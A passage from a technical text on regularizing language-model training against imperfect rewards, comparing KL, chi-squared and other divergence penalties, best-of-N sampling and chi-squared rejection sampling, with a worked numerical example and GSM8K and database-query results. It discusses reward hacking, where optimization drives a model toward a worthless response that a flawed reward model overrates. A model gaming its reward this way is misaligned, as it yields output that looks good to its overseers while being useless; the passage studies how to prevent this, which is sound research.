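As the one-in-a-million example showed, KL in the opposite direction and Jensen–Shannon do little to stop a rare, overrated response from becoming common. This weakness matters less when a program checks the answers, because a rare response that earns the reward is usually correct and can be what the developer hopes to find. A database query can still return the right rows by accident, but such errors are less of a threat than those of a learned reward model. The results of Li and colleagues are therefore no reason to use these divergences with learned rewards.

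Haldar and colleagues report that their f-divergence version of GRPO outperforms ordinary GRPO on mathematical reasoning, and that adding human preference data reduces reward hacking in safety training. These results don't rank penalties, because the method uses its f-divergence to separate good responses from bad ones, not as a penalty. The method also pairs each divergence with its own link function, which is a straight line for chi-squared but levels off for squared Hellinger. A difference between two versions could therefore come from either the divergence or the link.

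### Choosing among samples without training

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing N makes it more likely that at least one response is good, but also that the reward model greatly overrates one of them.

Suppose 10 percent of the reference's responses are good, with a true quality of 0.9, and nearly all the others are mediocre, with a quality of 0.5. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. One response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a reward of 1. Best-of-N then gives:

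| N | Chance of choosing the worthless response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 0.963 | 0.331 |

True quality peaks near N = 60 and then declines, while the average reward keeps rising. The KL divergence is a poor indicator of this decline because its upper bound, log N − 1 + 1/N, rises only from 3.1 to 8.2 between N = 60 and N = 10,000. The coverage coefficient can be as high as about N/2, which rises from 30 to 5,000 over the same range. The root mean squared error of the reward under the reference is 0.01 here, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the average error is 0.055 at N = 60 and 0.71 at N = 10,000. The actual error at N = 10,000 is 0.63, close to the bound.

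#### Rejection sampling with a chi-squared penalty

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes using rejection sampling to draw responses from a chi-squared-penalized policy instead. Rejection sampling produces samples from one distribution by discarding some samples from another.

The chi-squared choice rule makes rejection sampling practical. Under this rule, a response with reward r has a ratio of penalized-policy probability to reference probability equal to (r − θ)/κ, and one can estimate the cutoff θ from a batch of samples. One draws responses from the reference and accepts each with probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest possible ratio, so the accepted responses follow the penalized policy.

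With κ = 0.04 in the example, the cutoff is 0.5005, just above the reward of a mediocre response, and the largest ratio is about 12.5. The procedure rejects every mediocre response, accepts a good one 80 percent of the time, and always accepts the worthless one. But the worthless response is so rare that it makes up only 0.1 percent of accepted responses, and their average true quality is 0.899. Getting an accepted response takes 12.5 draws on average, and the chance of getting none in 60 draws is below 1 percent.

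Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will be accepted but doesn't change the distribution of accepted responses, so quality levels off instead of falling. Here κ sets how strongly the procedure optimizes the reward, independently of the number of samples, whereas in best-of-N the number of samples determines this too.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and κ = 0.05, the same approach takes at most 21 draws on average under a chi-squared penalty, but the average can be close to e^20, or about 485 million, under a KL penalty.

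#### What the method can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues measure how far the chosen response falls short of a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C, given a reward model with root mean squared error ε under the reference. They prove that, for any C of at least 16 that some policy attains, every method falls short by at least ¼√C·ε on some problem. With ε = 0.01 and C = 100, this bound is 0.025. More samples can't remove this shortfall, because it comes from the reward model's error.

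They prove that their method matches this limit up to constant factors, uses close to the fewest possible samples, and doesn't deteriorate as N grows. Best-of-N can also match the limit if N is well chosen, but only under a stricter condition that restricts the comparison policy's largest likelihood ratio, not just its average. Best-of-N's quality falls once N exceeds a critical value.

Their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show the same pattern. They used an imperfect reward model to choose among answers from several language models. With best-of-N, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the measured reward kept rising. With the chi-squared method, the measured reward stopped rising at a level that depended on κ, and accuracy held steady.

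Comparing the two methods at the same large N favours the chi-squared method, because best-of-N has then moved much further from the reference. It is fairer to compare each method at its best setting. In the worked example, the gap is then only 0.005, since best-of-60 already reaches 0.894. In the experiments, the chi-squared method sometimes reached a higher peak too, but its more dependable advantage is that a developer who doesn't know the best N can safely use a large one. The developer still has to choose κ, and too low a value brings back the problem. At κ = 0.0001 in the example, the worthless response has probability 0.10 and true quality falls to 0.81.

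### Penalties in published training methods

Despite these results, published training methods mostly use either a KL penalty or none. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers who trained on checkable answers and used a divergence had "almost universally adopted" the usual KL penalty. In 2026, Wu and colleagues described it as the choice in most practical implementations of learning from human feedback. Huang and colleagues regard a KL weight of 0.05 and one pass through the data as a standard setup for DPO.

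GRPO as originally published adds a KL penalty directly to its training loss. DAPO removes the penalty and keeps only a limit on each update, measured against the model's own recent version rather than the reference model. Once a token's probability has risen by 28 percent within an update, the loss gives no further incentive to raise it. Ten such updates in a row could still multiply a probability by about 12, so the limit stabilizes training but doesn't keep the model near its starting point.

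The DAPO and KL runs in the database experiment differed only in the KL penalty, so comparing them tests its effect directly. Single-attempt accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points on both Bird and Spider. With the penalty, pass@16 was 2.8 points higher on Bird and 3.9 points higher on Spider, but the average on the mathematics tests was 4.2 points lower. Raising the penalty's weight did not help, because above 0.02 the model learned the training task less well than with DAPO.
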